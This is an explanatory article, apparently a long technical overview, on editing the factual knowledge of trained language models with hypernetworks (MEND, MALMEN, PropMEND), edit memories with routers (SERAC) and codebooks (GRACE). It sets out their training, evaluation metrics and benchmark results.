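# Editing language models with hypernetworks, edit memories and codebooks: MEND, SERAC, GRACE and their successors

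## Editing a trained model, and the places an edit can be kept

Model editing, or knowledge editing, means changing what a trained language model answers on one matter without retraining the whole model. A model's training text ends at some date, so its answers don't reflect later changes in the world. In November 2021, OpenAI's large model GPT-3 still gave Theresa May as the British prime minister, more than two years after Boris Johnson had replaced her. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) opens with this example. Retraining a model to correct one fact is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) notes that training LLaMA took 21 days on 2,048 graphics processors and cost over $2.4 million.

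An editor is any procedure that makes such a change with less compute. The base model is the trained model before any edit, with its original weights.

### One edit and five questions

Suppose an edit pairs the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" with the new answer "Boris Johnson". (The example is from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, published in 2021, when Johnson was in office.) The edit contains one question and answer but affects many other questions. Its scope is the set of inputs whose correct answer it changes. Five test questions, most of them from the 2022 talk, cover the important cases.

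| Test question | Relation to the edit | Right result afterwards | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the prime minister of the UK? | the exact question | Boris Johnson | reliability |
| Who is the UK PM? | a rephrasing | Boris Johnson | generalization |
| Where is Boris Johnson the PM? | implied by the edit | the UK | coherence |
| Who is the UK deputy PM? | related, but outside the scope | same answer as before | locality |
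| What club does Messi play for? | unrelated | same answer as before | locality |

Reliability is how often the edited system gives the new answer to the exact input used in the edit. Generalization is how often it gives that answer to rephrasings. Locality is how well the system preserves its answers to inputs outside the edit's scope, and drawdown is the measured loss of locality. Coherence is whether the system's answers agree with one another and with what follows from the edit.

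Some papers call reliability "efficacy" and locality "specificity", as Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*. Many papers report a single "edit success" figure, which usually averages results on the exact question and its rephrasings, and sometimes includes implied questions. Two such figures are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of test questions.

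Drawdown has two definitions, and they can disagree. Mitchell and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, count the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the edited system and the base model give different answers. The survey by Mazzia and colleagues instead takes the proportional fall in test accuracy:

drawdown = 1 − (accuracy after editing ÷ accuracy before editing)

A change from one wrong answer to another raises the first number but does not change the second. This happened in the 2021 paper, when Mitchell and colleagues edited a small model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico. Asked for the vice president, the model gave a wrong name before the edit and López Obrador after it. The edit had affected a question it was not meant to change, but accuracy on that question was zero both times.

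The standard measure closest to coherence is portability. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as correct answers to questions downstream of the edit (aliases, causal consequences and reversed relations) and notes that many studies omit it. An edit can have the other properties without being portable. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) reports that its edits work in only one direction, so "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" need separate edits. Similarly, a system could name Johnson under every wording of the original question and still answer "true" to "Theresa May is the UK PM".

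Which questions fall within an edit's scope is partly a matter of judgement. A new prime minister often brings a new deputy, but the edit does not mention one, so the table marks the question about the deputy as out of scope. In practice, whoever builds the test set decides where the scope ends, and an editor that learns from such a set learns those decisions.

### Why fine-tuning on one example overfits

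A language model is a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word in the input, a layer takes in a list of numbers and passes on a new list, the hidden activation. Most of the work inside is multiplication by weight matrices, large tables of numbers that training has set. Ren and colleagues write a simplified layer as

h = φ(Wx)

where x is the incoming list, W a weight matrix, φ a simple function that acts on each number separately, and h the resulting activation. In some large models x has about 10,000 entries, so a single square W holds about 100 million weights.

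Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, here −log p(answer | question), which approaches zero as the probability the model assigns to the wanted answer approaches one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new examples, repeatedly moving each weight a small step against its gradient.

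When the Boris Johnson pair is the only example, the loss includes nothing about Messi, the deputy prime minister or the abbreviation "PM". Any weight change that makes "Boris Johnson" probable after that exact question will reduce the loss. The edit can therefore overfit in two ways, both of which occur. It can make the name probable after many other questions, or only after that one wording.

*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) measured the two failures. For question answering, it used zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of factual questions with human-written paraphrases. Fine-tuning all layers of a BART model made every edit succeed but left only 67.6% of the other answers unchanged. Accuracy on the test questions fell by only 4.5%, so measuring drawdown by accuracy would have missed most of the disturbance. For a fact-checking task with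 true-or-false labels, only the first layer of a BERT model was fine-tuned. Every edit again succeeded and 99.4% of the other predictions stayed the same, but the edit carried over to only 42.2% of paraphrases.

An edit damages answers to related questions more than answers to random ones. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records, to measure this. Each record contains a false statement to edit into the model, rephrasings of it, and prompts about neighbouring subjects whose answers should not change. One edit changes Pierre Curie's field to medicine, and a neighbouring prompt asks for the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. Before any edit, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J preferred the original answer on 83.0% of neighbouring prompts. After fine-tuning on the edit, it did so on 10.3%, although the edit itself succeeded 100% of the time.

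The same paper shows how easily a test can miss this. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-2 XL lowered its accuracy on zsRE's unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but lowered its score on CounterFact's neighbours from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two scores are computed slightly differently, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it. A locality score measured on questions like the one about Messi is therefore weak evidence of how an edit affects questions like the one about the deputy prime minister.

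Fine-tuning's poor reputation among editing researchers is still partly undeserved. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the usual code trains on each edit until the model has memorized it before moving to the next, so later edits overwrite earlier ones. When they returned to the ordinary practice of making repeated passes over the whole set of edits, the reliability of one fine-tuning method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 75.3% to 99.7%, and that of another from 3.8% to 90.5%. Updating on small batches of edits, instead of one at a time, also did less harm to the model's general abilities. These changes help when there are many edits to train on together, but not when there is only one. For edits that arrive one at a time, they suggest keeping every past edit and fine-tuning on the full set whenever a new one arrives.

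### Four places to keep an edit

The most direct place to keep an edit is the base weights, where editing changes W to W + ΔW. Fine-tuning does this, and so does MEND, a trained network that turns a gradient into a weight change. MEND is a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs another network's weights or a change to them. ROME (Meng and colleagues) and MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*) use a formula to calculate ΔW for middle layers. ROME edits one fact at a time, while MEMIT edits thousands together.

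An edited model of this kind runs as fast as before and needs no extra parts, but every later input passes through the altered matrix, including the question about Messi. Specialised methods can also overfit. *REACT*, a 2025 paper on the problem, gives the example of an edit that moves the basketball player Luka Dončić to the Lakers. When asked who he plays with, the edited model may also answer "Lakers" instead of naming a teammate. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that models edited with two weight-writing methods assign the edited facts average probabilities of 98–99%, well above those an unedited model assigns to facts it recalls.

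An adapter stores the change separately from W. In the common low-rank form, LoRA, the layer computes φ(Wx + BAx), where W stays frozen and B and A are two thin matrices. With activations of 10,000 entries and a rank of 8, B and A together hold 160,000 numbers, against W's 100 million. Deleting them restores the base model exactly. While the adapter is active, though, BAx is added for every input, unless the editor also has a router, which decides whether a stored edit applies to an input, and which one. According to *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), methods that add adapters achieve high locality but slow down answers and have trouble with large numbers of edits.

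An edit can also be stored as a replacement activation at one layer. GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a codebook to one layer, where it compares the incoming activation with stored ones. If one is close enough, GRACE replaces the layer's output with a learned substitute, which the later layers then use.

Finally, the edit can be kept outside the base model, as text or in a second model. SERAC has a list of edits, a relevance classifier and a second model. The classifier routes any question that matches a stored edit to the second model, which answers without the base model. A simpler method copies the matching edit into the prompt and lets the base model answer.

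Ren and colleagues also sort editors into four families, but they split the weight-writing methods in two by how each finds ΔW, and they group GRACE and SERAC together as external memory. Separating GRACE from SERAC is more useful for questions of locality and coherence, because GRACE's substitute still passes through the remaining layers of the base model, while SERAC's second model relies only on its own training.

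### Three meanings of "leaves the base model untouched"

Papers on editing often advertise that a method preserves the base model. The phrase can stand for three different claims.

One way a method can preserve the base model is to leave it unchanged while the editor is trained. Editable Neural Networks, a forerunner of MEND, instead retrains the base model first so that later edits are easier to make, which can change its answers before any edit is made. MEND leaves the base model unchanged during training. A comparison table in the 2021 paper by Mitchell and colleagues lists MEND as preserving the model, but the caption limits this to the time before an edit.

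Another test is whether applying an edit leaves the base weights unchanged. MEND fails this test because it produces a change to those weights. SERAC and GRACE pass, as do hypernetworks that write an adapter. With a method that passes, the operator can delete an edit and have the old model back.

The remaining claim is that the model gives the same answer to a given input as it did before the edit. This is the one whose failure a user would notice, and the other two claims don't guarantee it. For example, an adapter that is always on can change any answer even though every base weight stays frozen.

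What can secure it is a router that declines. Mitchell and colleagues state SERAC's rule in two lines. Let β be the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for the stored edit that best matches the input x. Then

- if β < 0.5, the output is the base model's answer to x;
- if β ≥ 0.5, the output is the second model's answer, given x and the matching edit.

When the classifier sends an out-of-scope input to the base model, drawdown on that input is zero by construction, however many edits are on the list. When it sends the input to the second model, freezing the base model's weights gives no protection, because the second model produces the answer. In the same paper's error analysis, the classifier was right on 96.7% of out-of-scope questions chosen to resemble the edit, while the second model, tested on such questions by itself, was right on 4.2%. Out of a thousand such questions, about 967 would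 therefore get exactly the base model's answer, and about 33 would go to a model that is nearly always wrong on them.

GRACE has the same structure, with a distance in place of a score. Each stored activation has a radius, and an input that falls outside every radius gets the layer's original output. Hartvigsen and colleagues note that a larger starting radius makes edits generalize more but also interfere more with unrelated inputs.

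When a router does not send a query to a stored edit, the model gives its old answer, even if that answer should have changed. If the router misses "Who is the UK PM?", the reply is still Theresa May, because the weights that produce it are unchanged, as are those behind the answer about Messi.

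## MEND: a trained network that turns a gradient into a weight change

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) starts from the same gradient as fine-tuning but passes it through a small network before applying it. Mitchell and colleagues train this network in advance on many thousands of practice edits, penalizing it whenever an edit fails on a rephrasing or disturbs an unrelated answer. Because MEND has no router, whether the model still names Messi's club correctly after an edit depends on how MEND changed the shared weights.

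### Two earlier ways to learn editing

Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, train the base model so that a few ordinary gradient steps will later make a clean edit. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_base + c_edit · L_edit + c_loc · L_loc

L_base is the model's usual loss. L_edit is positive if a fixed number of gradient steps fails to make a practice edit, and L_loc measures how much those steps change the model's predictions on other inputs. The two constants set the weight of editing relative to the model's main task.

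They tested this on a small image classifier with 1,000 separate edits, each assigning a random label to one test image. After ordinary training, the best gradient method changed the classifier's error rate by an average of 1.77 percentage points per edit. Editable training cut that to 0.86 points and barely affected the error rate before editing (6.31%, against 6.3%). Raising c_loc tenfold cut the change further, to 0.65 points, but increased the error rate before editing to 7.19%. Memory is another problem for large models. The method trains every weight and, according to Mitchell and colleagues, needs a second copy of the original model for comparison. They could not run it on their largest models.

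De Cao and colleagues leave the base model alone and train a separate hypernetwork, KnowledgeEditor. A recurrent network reads the question, the old answer and the new answer as text. From this it produces a mask M, an offset B and a number g between 0 and 1, which turn the fine-tuning gradient ∇W into a weight change:

ΔW = g · (M ⊙ ∇W + B)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so the mask controls how much of the gradient reaches each weight.

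One of their experiments compared two ways of enforcing locality. The first version of the editor had to keep the new weights close to the old ones. The second had to keep the model's predicted probabilities on other inputs close to their original values, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. On question answering, the first version left only 46.7% of other answers unchanged, while the second left 98.7% unchanged. Evidently, a small change to the weights can make a large change to the answers, so an editor has to control the answers directly. MEND also uses a KL penalty.

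However, KnowledgeEditor did not scale. When Mitchell and colleagues ran it on GPT-J, about 1% of its edits succeeded. They suspect that mapping text directly to weight changes is too hard, and that the mask is too coarse. M and B are each built from two vectors, regardless of the edit's length, to keep the editor small.

### Why one token's gradient is an outer product

MEND's main idea comes from a fact about gradients. Take one token (a word or piece of a word) and one weight matrix W. The matrix multiplies the incoming activation u to give z = Wu, so entry i of the output is

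z_i = W_i1·u_1 + W_i2·u_2 + … + W_id·u_d

The weight W_ij appears only in z_i, where it multiplies u_j. Let δ_i be the rate at which the loss rises as z_i rises. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, produces these numbers anyway. By the chain rule, the gradient for W_ij is then

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i · u_j

or, for the whole matrix, ∇W = δuᵀ. This is an outer product: a table in which the entry at row i and column j is the i-th number of one list times the j-th number of another. The table has d² entries, but the two lists that determine it have only 2d. With activations of 10,000 numbers, that means 20,000 inputs for the editor instead of 100 million.

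Without this shortcut, a learned gradient editor would be too large to be practical. Even a linear editor that took in the full matrix and output only two lists would need 2d³ weights, or two trillion at this size. MEND takes in u and δ instead, and its network grows only in proportion to d.

A question and answer contain many tokens, each with its own pair of u and δ, and the full gradient is the sum of the outer products of these pairs. MEND transforms each pair separately and adds the results. A longer edit can therefore produce a more complex weight change, which KnowledgeEditor's fixed mask does not allow.

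### The editor network and its training

For each token, MEND joins u and δ into one list, passes it through a network with two small stages, and splits the output into two new lists. These are the pseudo-activation ũ and the pseudo-delta δ̃, and they take the place of u and δ in the weight update:

W_new = W − α · δ̃ũᵀ

The step size α is a single learned number for each layer. In the GPT models, Mitchell and colleagues edit the feed-forward matrices, which process each token on its own, in the last three blocks of layers. These matrices have two shapes, and those of the same shape share an editor network, apart from a small adjustment for each layer.

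The editor starts as an identity function because each stage adds a term to its input, and that term is initially zero. An untrained MEND therefore returns u and δ unchanged, so training starts close to an ordinary fine-tuning step instead of from noise. MEND also normalizes each entry of u and δ to have mean zero and variance one over the training edits, because the two can differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

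On some tasks, MEND fails without the identity start or normalization. On distilGPT-2, a small text generator, full MEND reached an edit success of 0.86 (the average over exact inputs and their rephrasings), compared with 0.27 without the identity start and 0.02 without normalization. The effect was smaller for question answering with BART, where edit success was 0.94 without the identity start and 0.97 without normalization, compared with more than 0.99 for the full version.

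One step of training goes as follows.

1. Draw a practice edit, a rephrasing of it, and an unrelated question chosen at random.
2. Compute the gradient for the edit, run it through the editor, and apply the result to get temporary edited weights.
3. Compute the loss: L = 0.1 · [−log p_edited(new answer | rephrasing)] + KL(p_base ‖ p_edited), with the KL term taken on the unrelated question.
4. Adjust the editor's own weights to reduce this loss, and go back to the original base weights for the next practice edit.

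Training the editor takes less than a day on one GPU, even for a model with more than ten billion weights. Each edit then requires one gradient computation and one pass through the editor. The base model's weights change only when an edit is applied.

### A worked edit in two dimensions

Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and puts out two. For some edit, MEND produces the pseudo-activation ũ = (1, 2) and the pseudo-delta δ̃ = (0.5, −1), with a step size of 0.1. For any later input x, the layer's output changes by

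−0.1 · δ̃ · (ũ · x)

where ũ · x is the overlap between x and the pseudo-activation: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The direction of the change is always the same. Only its size depends on the input.

| Later input x | Overlap with (1, 2) | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 5 | (−0.25, 0.5) |
| (2, 1) | 4 | (−0.2, 0.4) |
| (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

An input at right angles to the pseudo-activation gets the same output as before the edit. If (2, −1) came from the question about Messi, this layer's output for that question would not change. But if (2, 1) came from the question about the deputy prime minister, its output would move 80% as far as the edited question's. After passing through the later layers, that shift might have no effect on the model's answer, or it might change the answer to "Boris Johnson".

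The editor can produce a better direction for the weight change, whereas plain fine-tuning always uses the layer's actual input. If that input had been (2, 1.5), fine-tuning would have made its change along a direction that overlaps (2, −1) by 2.5, so the layer's output for the Messi question would have changed too. The pseudo-activation (1, 2) still overlaps the edited question by 5 but has zero overlap with (2, −1), so the output for the Messi question stays the same.

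The formula does not guarantee that the editor will choose good directions, though. The editor avoids directions that affect other questions only to the extent that training penalized it for using them, and that penalty was based on unrelated questions drawn at random. A question drawn this way is far more likely to resemble the one about Messi than the one about the deputy prime minister.

### What MEND achieved in 2021

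Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on some of the largest models then publicly available, including GPT-J, with six billion weights, and T5-XXL, with eleven billion. T5-XXL answered zsRE questions. GPT-J had to continue a Wikipedia passage with ten specified tokens, and its "rephrasings" were the same passage with the beginning cut off. Drawdown for GPT-J is the rise in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

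| Editor | GPT-J edit success | GPT-J drawdown | T5-XXL edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 0.36 | 0.109 | 0.85 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.04 |
| MEND | 0.88 | 0.031 | 0.89 |

MEND did clearly well on GPT-J, making more successful edits than fine-tuning with a quarter of the drawdown. The T5-XXL result is much less impressive. MEND beat fine-tuning by only two points in edit success, and drawdown was below 0.001 for all four editors, so this locality test could not show which of them best preserved the model's other behavior. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the T5 models were not fully trained on question answering, in which case any edit would also give them a little more training on the task.

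MEND's advantage in 2021 was that it still worked on models with ten billion weights. On small models it had no general advantage. Editable Neural Networks did better on distilGPT-2 (0.93 success and 0.094 drawdown, against MEND's 0.86 and 0.225), and KnowledgeEditor matched MEND's 0.98 success on BART.

The examples in the paper's appendix show more about locality than the averages do. A T5 model with 770 million weights answered that Mahindra made the Astra, and MEND corrected this to Opel. After the edit, the model still gave Ford for the Mustang, Tesla for the Model S and Jeep for the Wrangler, but it answered "Opel" for the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, which it had previously got right. Similarly, after an edit naming Michael Jackson as the artist behind *Thriller*, the model credited him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*.

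MEND's edits also failed to carry over to some rephrasings of a question. After MEND corrected the model's answer about who designed the Burj Khalifa, the model gave the new answer to "What firm was behind the design for the Burj Khalifa?" but not to the clumsier "What firm did the Burj Khalifa?"

The two-dimensional layer suggests a cause for the car errors. Questions about car makers probably produce similar activations, so a change written for the Astra also affects many of them. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the errors to training data in which the unrelated questions were too easy, and suggest that training on harder ones, such as a question about the Golf, might teach the editor to leave those answers unchanged. That would help with the kinds of near neighbour in the training set, but the penalty would still not guarantee that other answers stay the same.

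### Many edits: interference and stale editors

To make several edits at once, MEND computes a weight change for each edit and adds them up. Mitchell and colleagues measured how much this reduces performance on BART, training an editor for each batch size.

| Edits at once | MEND edit success | MEND accuracy drawdown | Editable Neural Networks edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.002 | 0.99 |
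| 5 | 0.97 | 0.005 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.011 | 0.35 |
| 75 | 0.78 | 0.011 | 0.16 |
| 125 | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

MEND gets worse much more slowly than its predecessor as edits are added, but at 125 edits a third of the tested answers are wrong. Most of the damage is to the edits themselves, since the loss of accuracy on other questions levels off at about one point.

The toy layer shows how edits can interfere with one another. If we add a second edit with pseudo-activation (2, 1) and pseudo-delta (−0.5, 1), the first edit still contributes (−0.25, 0.5) at the input (1, 2), but the second contributes (0.2, −0.4). The sum is (−0.05, 0.1), a fifth of the intended change. The second edit is also reduced to a fifth at its own input. Each edit would have worked alone, but each was computed without accounting for the other.

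MEND also has trouble with edits made one after another, because every u and δ its editor receives during training comes from the original base model. The first real edit changes the weights, so layers above the edited matrix receive different activations, the gradients coming back down change, and the averages used for normalization no longer match the model. The editor still applies a mapping that suited the old weights. *Massive Editing for Large Language Model via Meta Learning* (Tan, Zhang and Fu, 2023) describes this as overfitting to the model's present state, which allows only a few updates before the editor needs retraining. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual breaking point for hypernetwork editors at around 100 sequential edits.

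### MALMEN and training on sequences

Tan and colleagues avoid the stale editor by making all the edits in one batch, which means they have to solve the interference problem. Their editor, MALMEN, has the same network as MEND but combines the separate weight changes differently. For each token in the batch, it works out how far that token's own change would have moved the layer's output. It then looks for one weight change S that produces all of these shifts as nearly as possible. If the columns of U are the layer's inputs and the columns of D the wanted shifts, this is a least-squares problem with a known solution:

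S = DUᵀ(UUᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The learned number λ penalizes large weight changes and keeps the calculation stable.

Assume that the toy layer's actual inputs for the two edits are also (1, 2) and (2, 1). With λ at zero, the exact solution is a matrix with rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.5, 0.5), which gives both edits their full shift. But the same matrix moves (2, −1), the input that the first edit left untouched, by (0.75, −1.5), three times the intended size of either edit. The inputs for the two edits span both dimensions of the layer, so no direction is guaranteed to stay unchanged. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but each additional edit whose input points in a new direction leaves fewer directions with that guarantee.

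With 512 simultaneous edits on GPT-2, adding up the changes as MEND does gave 52.2% success on the exact questions, while the least-squares solution gave 99.7%. The least-squares solution also raised the locality score on a BERT fact-checker from 72.9% to 89.5%. With 8,192 edits on GPT-J, MALMEN got 99.7% of exact questions and 92.8% of rephrasings right. Tan and colleagues rearranged the training computation so that memory use grows only slowly with the number of edits. A batch of 16,384 edits on GPT-J took 12.25 hours on one GPU, including training the editor, compared with 33.75 hours for the formula-based MEMIT.

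MALMEN suits an operator who can collect corrections and apply them together. To keep the editor from going stale when edits arrive one at a time, Li and colleagues developed RLEdit, which trains the editor on whole sequences of edits. Each training edit starts from the weights produced by the previous one. The loss at each step also covers several earlier edits, with less weight on older ones, and penalizes large updates. They report good performance after more than 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each.

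*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for such long runs. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, existing methods began to significantly damage both general knowledge and earlier edits after about 5,000 sequential edits. HiEdit adds a second network that chooses which layers to change for each edit. It alters half as many layers as RLEdit and scores 8.48% better on average. Training on sequences has raised the number of edits a model can take before it breaks down well beyond 100, but later edits still change the same weights as earlier ones.

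### PropMEND: training on what an edit implies

MEND's training rewards correct answers to rephrased questions but includes no questions about what follows from an edit, and the resulting editor handles those poorly. MALMEN has the same weakness. Tan and colleagues note that after an edit giving Paris as the capital of France, the change does not carry over when the model is asked which country Paris is the capital of.

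*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) keeps MEND's network but replaces the rephrasing in the training loss with questions whose answers depend on the new fact. If the edit is that Keir Starmer became prime minister of the UK, the editor has to change the weights so that the model can answer what year the prime minister was born. PropMEND also computes its starting gradient over every token of a plain statement, so the fact doesn't have to be written as a question and answer, and it edits lower layers than MEND does.

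The first test used RippleEdit, a set of questions about the consequences of edits, and a Llama model with one billion weights. Liu and colleagues separated questions whose answer appears word for word in the edit from the rest, because a model can get the first kind right by copying.

| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% |
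| MEMIT (better of two versions) | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

MEND taught the model to repeat the new answer but not to work out its consequences. On questions that needed some reasoning, the edited model scored slightly below the unedited one. PropMEND more than doubled the unedited model's score. Its effect on locality is harder to interpret. Accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.4% on questions that the edit should not affect and whose answers it does not contain, so the model must have changed at least some of its answers.

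Many RippleEdit questions need background facts that a model this small has not learned, so Liu and colleagues built a second test from invented people and companies linked to well-known things. For example, one edit adds the fact that Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, and a test question is which currency is used in the country where he was born. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, PropMEND answered 64.0% of such questions correctly. MEND answered 12.3%, and putting the fact in the prompt gave 63.1%. When the researchers went back to training a version of PropMEND on rephrasings, its score fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the choice of training questions.

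That gain shrinks quickly on material unlike the training data. Accuracy was 34.7% with real-world entities absent from PropMEND's training and 33.3% with unfamiliar relations (for example, a question about a country's capital when no training question was about capitals). With both unfamiliar, it was 17.7%, compared with 9.1% for the unedited model. More training did not fix this. A hypernetwork with 3.4 billion weights, more than twice the size of the model it edits, was trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000. It reached 98.5% on familiar material but 17.8% with both entities and relations unfamiliar.

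PropMEND therefore seems to learn much more about the particular relations and entities it was trained on than about how to make a model use new facts in general. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and found in early trials that PropMEND tends to degrade long answers. On the set where PropMEND scored 17.7%, the same model scored 51.9% when the fact was written into its prompt instead.

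## SERAC: a list of edits, a relevance classifier and a second model

MEND writes every edit into weights that all inputs share, so its training can discourage side effects but not rule them out. SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual model), introduced by Mitchell and colleagues in 2022, does not change those weights. It stores edits as text and adds two small networks. A scope classifier decides whether a stored edit applies to an input, and if one does, a counterfactual model answers as if that edit were true.

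### From question to answer

SERAC stores each edit z as text, usually a question followed by its new answer. For an input x, the classifier gives each edit a score g(z, x) between 0 and 1. If the highest score is at least 0.5, the counterfactual model answers using both the input and the highest-scoring edit. Otherwise, or if the list is empty, the base model answers.

Mitchell and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier. The embedding classifier turns the edit and the input separately into lists of numbers and measures the distance d between them. It treats −d² as the logarithm of the score, so

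g(z, x) = exp(−d²)

The score falls to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.83, so each edit covers every input within that distance. An operator can compute the edits' embeddings in advance, so a new input requires only one pass through the network and a search for the nearest edit. The cross-attention classifier takes the edit and the input as a single text, which lets it compare them word by word but requires a separate pass for every stored edit.

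The talk by Mitchell and colleagues shows the system with three edits on its list: Boris Johnson is prime minister, hydrogen cyanide is poisonous, and Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. For the question "Is Messi at Barça?", the classifier picks the edit about Messi and the counterfactual model answers "No". The edit mentions neither Barcelona nor the word "no", so the counterfactual model has to infer the answer. The question "Why is the sky blue?" matches nothing on the list, so the base model answers "Rayleigh scattering".

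Harder questions can go wrong in either direction. The distances below are invented to show how this happens with the edit about Johnson.

| Question | Distance | Score | Which model answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the UK PM? (in scope) | 0.3 | 0.91 | counterfactual model | Boris Johnson, correct |
| Where is Boris Johnson the PM? (hard in-scope) | 0.9 | 0.44 | base model | the old answer, so the edit has no effect |
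| Who is the UK deputy PM? (hard out-of-scope) | 0.7 | 0.61 | counterfactual model | possibly "Boris Johnson", wrong |

Moving the threshold would not fix both errors, because any radius wide enough to include the implied question, at a distance of 0.9, also includes the question about the deputy, at 0.7. The classifier has to learn an embedding that places implied questions closer to the edit than questions that only resemble it.

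### Training the two networks

Both networks learn from a set of practice edits, and they train separately. Each practice edit z comes with an in-scope question x_in, its correct answer y_in, and an out-of-scope question x_out. The classifier's loss is

L_classifier = −average of [log g(z, x_in) + log(1 − g(z, x_out))]

It is small when in-scope questions score near one and out-of-scope questions near zero. The counterfactual model has an ordinary language-modelling loss:

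L_counterfactual = −average of log p(y_in | z, x_in)

Neither formula includes the base model, so the compute needed to train the editor does not increase with the base model's size. MEND, by contrast, runs forward and backward passes through the base model at every training step.

Only the classifier's loss includes out-of-scope questions, so the counterfactual model never trains on questions for which the retrieved edit is irrelevant. This probably explains why it answers so few of them correctly when the classifier sends them to it by mistake.

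### The argument against gradients

Mitchell and colleagues stopped using gradients because they suspected that a gradient carries too little information about an edit's scope. They cite earlier research suggesting that different parts of a network's weights can specialise in different inputs. If "Who is the UK PM?" and "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" depend on largely separate weights, the gradient for the first question would contain little information about the second, however an editor transformed it. SERAC's networks instead take the text of the edit as input, where the connection between the two questions is visible.

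The SERAC experiments fit the hypothesis that a gradient is a poor signal for an edit's scope, but they do not test it on its own. Besides not using gradients to make edits, SERAC differs from MEND in having a router, a second model and a separate record of each edit. A later method, PropMEND, is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. It also starts from a gradient, yet it learned to carry single edits over to implied questions, though mostly for familiar kinds of relation. A gradient may still be a poor signal for scope in general, but it evidently contains more information than MEND's results suggested.

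### Four tests

Mitchell and colleagues compared SERAC with gradient-based editors on four problems, three of which they introduced. The first, QA, uses zsRE questions with simple rephrasings and measures drawdown on randomly chosen questions. The base model is T5-large, with 770 million weights, and the counterfactual model is the much smaller T5-small.

QA-hard keeps the same edits but adds implied questions and true-or-false questions. One edit classifies the USS Lawrence as a Gearing-class destroyer. An in-scope true-or-false question is whether the Lawrence was a Paulding-class destroyer, and an out-of-scope question is what type of ship the USS Sumner was. The editor has to change the model's answer about the Lawrence but not its answer about the Sumner.

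The fact-checking test uses VitaminC, a set of more than 400,000 combinations of evidence and claims taken from Wikipedia revisions. Each edit is a sentence of evidence, such as a report that Idaho had 50 confirmed coronavirus cases on March 23. After this edit, the model should accept the claim that Idaho had fewer than 70 cases before March 24, 2020. The hard out-of-scope claims can be very close to the evidence. In one example, the evidence covers American football results from 1995 to 2018 and the claim covers 1995 to 2017. The base model is a BERT fact-checker trained on a 2017 copy of Wikipedia.

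ConvSent (conversational sentiment) tests edits that give a topic and a sentiment, such as "Topic: singing in the shower. Sentiment: positive", rather than a question and answer. Each edit should change only how a chatbot talks about that topic. The set covers 15,989 topics, and the base model is BlenderBot, a small dialogue model with 90 million weights.

Each cell in the table gives edit success, then drawdown. QA, QA-hard and fact-checking used ten simultaneous edits, and ConvSent used five.

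| Editor | QA | QA-hard | Fact-checking | ConvSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.572 / 0.054 | 0.321 / 0.109 | 0.601 / 0.002 | not applicable |
| Lookup | 0.944 / 0.051 | 0.515 / 0.132 | 0.565 / 0.010 | not applicable |
| MEND | 0.823 / 0.187 | 0.478 / 0.255 | 0.598 / 0.021 | 0.494 / 2.149 |
| Retrieve-and-prompt | 0.487 / 0.030 | 0.278 / 0.027 | 0.627 / 0.010 | 0.506 / 0 |
| SERAC | 0.986 / 0.009 | 0.913 / 0.028 | 0.877 / 0.051 | 0.991 / 0 |

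Lookup is a very simple editor with no training. It stores the base model's average hidden activation for each edited question. When a new question's activation falls within a fixed distance of a stored one, it returns the stored answer word for word. Lookup did better than MEND on QA, so a test of simple rephrasings and random questions doesn't show that an editor needs to learn anything. Its success fell to 0.515 on QA-hard, where a stored answer such as "Boris Johnson" cannot be right for a true-or-false question, even if Lookup matches the question to the correct edit.

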